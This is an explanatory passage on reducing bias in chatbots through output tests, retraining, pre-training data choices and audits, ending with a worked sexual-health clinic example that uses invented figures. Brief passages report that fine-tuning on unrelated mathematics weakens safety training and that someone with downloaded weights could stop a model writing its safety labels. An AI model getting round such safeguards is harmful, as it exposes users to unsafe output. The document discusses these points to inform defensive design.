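Developers who already have an output test can use its results to retrain the generator, as Google did with the 800,000 turns of dialogue that passed LaMDA's classifiers. The generator learns to predict each approved reply from the conversation before it. Developers can also pair an approved draft with a rejected one for the same request and train the generator on these pairs using direct preference optimisation.

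At best, a generator trained on its own approved drafts learns to write responses that would have passed the test anyway. It also learns the test's mistakes, and if the test doesn't change the balance of men and women, the training won't either.

In the earlier example of a service that writes 100,000 responses a day, the test catches 1,800 of the 2,000 inappropriate ones. Suppose retraining removes 90% of the kinds of response that the test catches and none of the kinds it misses. The table shows how many inappropriate responses would reach users each day.

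| | With the test | Without the test |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 200 | 2,000 |
| Retrained generator | 200 | 380 |

With the test running, users are no safer than before, though they get fewer refusals. The test's recall falls from 90% to 47% because it cannot detect most of the remaining problems. To reduce the 200 responses that the test misses, the developer needs people to find and label examples of them.

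Li, Tang and colleagues used a small version of the guard model Qwen3Guard to label each passage of up to about 100 words in the pre-training text as safe or unsafe, and inserted the labels into the text. The model trained on this text learned to label its own writing and stop after an unsafe passage. In the invented medical world, this cut harmful answers under the same kind of attack to 7.6%, with 75.0% accuracy on safe questions. A model trained this way may also learn the guard's errors about groups of people. In Stranisci and colleagues' audit, a larger Qwen3Guard model flagged 68.3% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 43.6% of those mentioning cisgender people.

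### Which stage of training biases come from

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pre-trained models, OLMo and T5, each on its own dataset and on the other's, to separate the effects of pre-training and fine-tuning. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, including the framing effect, in which a model might prefer a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate".

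They treated each model's scores as a point in space and checked whether models grouped together by pre-training or by fine-tuning data. One measure was the silhouette score, which is an average over the models of:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is a model's average distance from others in its own group, and b is its average distance from the nearest other group. Perfectly separated groups would score 1. Grouping by pre-trained model scored 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.028, and random groups scored 0.014. Pre-training evidently mattered more than fine-tuning data, though 0.104 is weak grouping. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

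Fine-tuning also had large effects on some biases. Before fine-tuning, T5 and OLMo both scored close to zero on one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. After their original fine-tuning, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. To explain this, Itzhak and colleagues distinguish latent bias, which a model acquires in pre-training, from observed bias, which fine-tuning can strengthen or weaken. Only a few of the 32 biases concern social groups, so these results are indirect evidence about stereotypes.

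Yahia and colleagues' work on internal states is more direct evidence that retraining leaves stereotype associations in place. The strength of the stereotyped preferences did change, with occupational stereotypes becoming 14.1% stronger in OLMo 2 and 8.9% weaker in Llama 3.2. The researchers conclude that effective debiasing requires action during pre-training, but none of their 25 recipes offers a reliable alternative to retraining.

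Some preferences come from later training. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) followed OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct through its training and found that its preference for harmless options appeared mainly during direct preference optimisation. A related model went through the same stages but did not acquire the preference, apparently because its paired examples rewarded good reasoning rather than good conduct. Raters or models that choose between responses can presumably add a social bias in the same way, so developers should audit the generator before and after each stage.

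### When the model runs without its test

An output test protects only people who use the model through the service that runs the test. A hospital might download an open model to keep patient records on its own computers, and it would then be using the model without the test. A company might screen its public chatbot but let staff use the same model through a programming interface with no test. In the example above, either group would get inappropriate responses at the original generator's rate of 2%, or at 0.38% if the generator had been retrained.

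Retraining builds protection into a model's weights, so copies of the model keep it, but later fine-tuning can weaken it. In Maini and colleagues' experiment, models with ordinary pre-training complied with almost no harmful requests after safety training. Fine-tuning them on mathematics problems unrelated to safety then nearly quadrupled their compliance rate. The rate changed much less in models with safer pre-training.

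The researchers also tried marking unsafe text with a special tag, so that the system could avoid drafts likely to lead to it. After the mathematics training, the model complied with about 8% of harmful requests if they had added the tags in pre-training, and about 30% if they had added them only in fine-tuning.

Li, Tang and colleagues' method also builds a form of output test into the weights. But they assumed attackers could reach the model only through its developer's interfaces. Someone with a downloaded copy could probably stop the model from writing the safety labels, so a developer releasing an open model should not rely on the labels alone.

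### Matching the remedy to the bias

The table draws on evidence from this section and earlier ones. It separates stereotypes that appear in a response from the associations behind them, because the two have different remedies.

| Problem | Remedy with the best evidence | Strength of the evidence | Use of an output test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open abuse | Output test, with light data filtering if the developer pre-trains the model | Strong | Main remedy |
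| Stereotype in a response | Small detector fine-tuned on stereotypes | Good on short texts, limited on long chatbot answers | Main remedy |
| Underlying stereotype association | Balancing references to groups in the corpus | Promising, but mostly from small models | Blocks some of the results |
| Perspectival bias | Written rules for the generator and a policy-reading guard | Mostly argument | Checks the rules |
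| Semantic haze | More text on the subject, or a reliable source to consult | Moderate | Blocks bad answers but cannot write good ones |
| Distributional bias | Setting proportions in the generator, then auditing many responses | Good for narrow tasks such as biographies | Little use on single responses |

Most organisations that deploy a chatbot do not pre-train it, so they cannot balance its training data. They can still choose between suppliers and ask what each one removed from that data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a language model whose developers filtered sexual content and personal data from the corpus before safety training. They promise more tailored filtering for individual harms in future.

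### A sexual health chatbot

Suppose a clinic is considering renting a generator like this for a chatbot that answers patients' questions about sexual health. Blocklists meant to remove pornography have sometimes removed sex education too, so the clinic should test the generator on sexual health questions before signing a contract.

Keeling recommends that healthcare providers audit models for biases in meaning as well as gaps in accuracy. The clinic collects questions from patients and staff, has a language model write variations, and asks clinicians and patients to label the answers. The questions include requests to define terms about gender identity, because Keeling warns that a chatbot may define them in stigmatising language. The table shows invented results with the output test switched off.

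| Finding | Frequency | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped or insulting remarks | 12 of 2,000 answers | Output test with a bias detector |
| Risks described only as "mild" or "unlikely" | 90 of 300 answers about treatments | Instruction to give figures |
| False or vague advice about *nikah* | 36 of 40 answers | Guide for the chatbot to consult |
| Urgent advice for only one of two names | One name in 60 of 500 pairs, the other in 25 | Removing names from messages |

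The output test suits the first problem because the remarks are rare and the generator can usually write a better answer. A test with 80% recall and a 2% false positive rate would catch about 10 of the 12 remarks and block about 40 acceptable answers. The clinic could ask the generator for a second draft whenever the test blocks an answer.

Blocking would be a poor way to deal with "mild" because it would reject 30% of answers about treatments. The clinic should first instruct the generator to state how likely and how large an effect is. To limit the framing effect, it could also ask for both sides of a statistic, such as how many patients have a side effect and how many don't. A policy-reading guard can then catch answers that don't follow the instruction.

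For questions about *nikah*, 90% of the answers are bad, so asking for new drafts would rarely help. Until the guide is ready, the chatbot should pass these questions to a member of staff.

The difference between names is seven percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The output test cannot correct it. Removing names from messages before the generator reads them eliminates this cue, but a patient's dialect may still reveal their background. For symptoms that could be urgent, the clinic could use fixed questions and rules that its doctors have approved.

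The clinic then repeats the audit with every remedy switched on, because one can interfere with another. The test might flag accurate answers from the new guide just because they mention Islam and sex. If so, the clinic should retrain the test with matched pairs of acceptable and offensive answers.

The clinic should also check who else uses the generator. If staff use the same model to draft letters to patients, the clinic can run those drafts through the same test and give the letter-writing tool the same instructions and guide.
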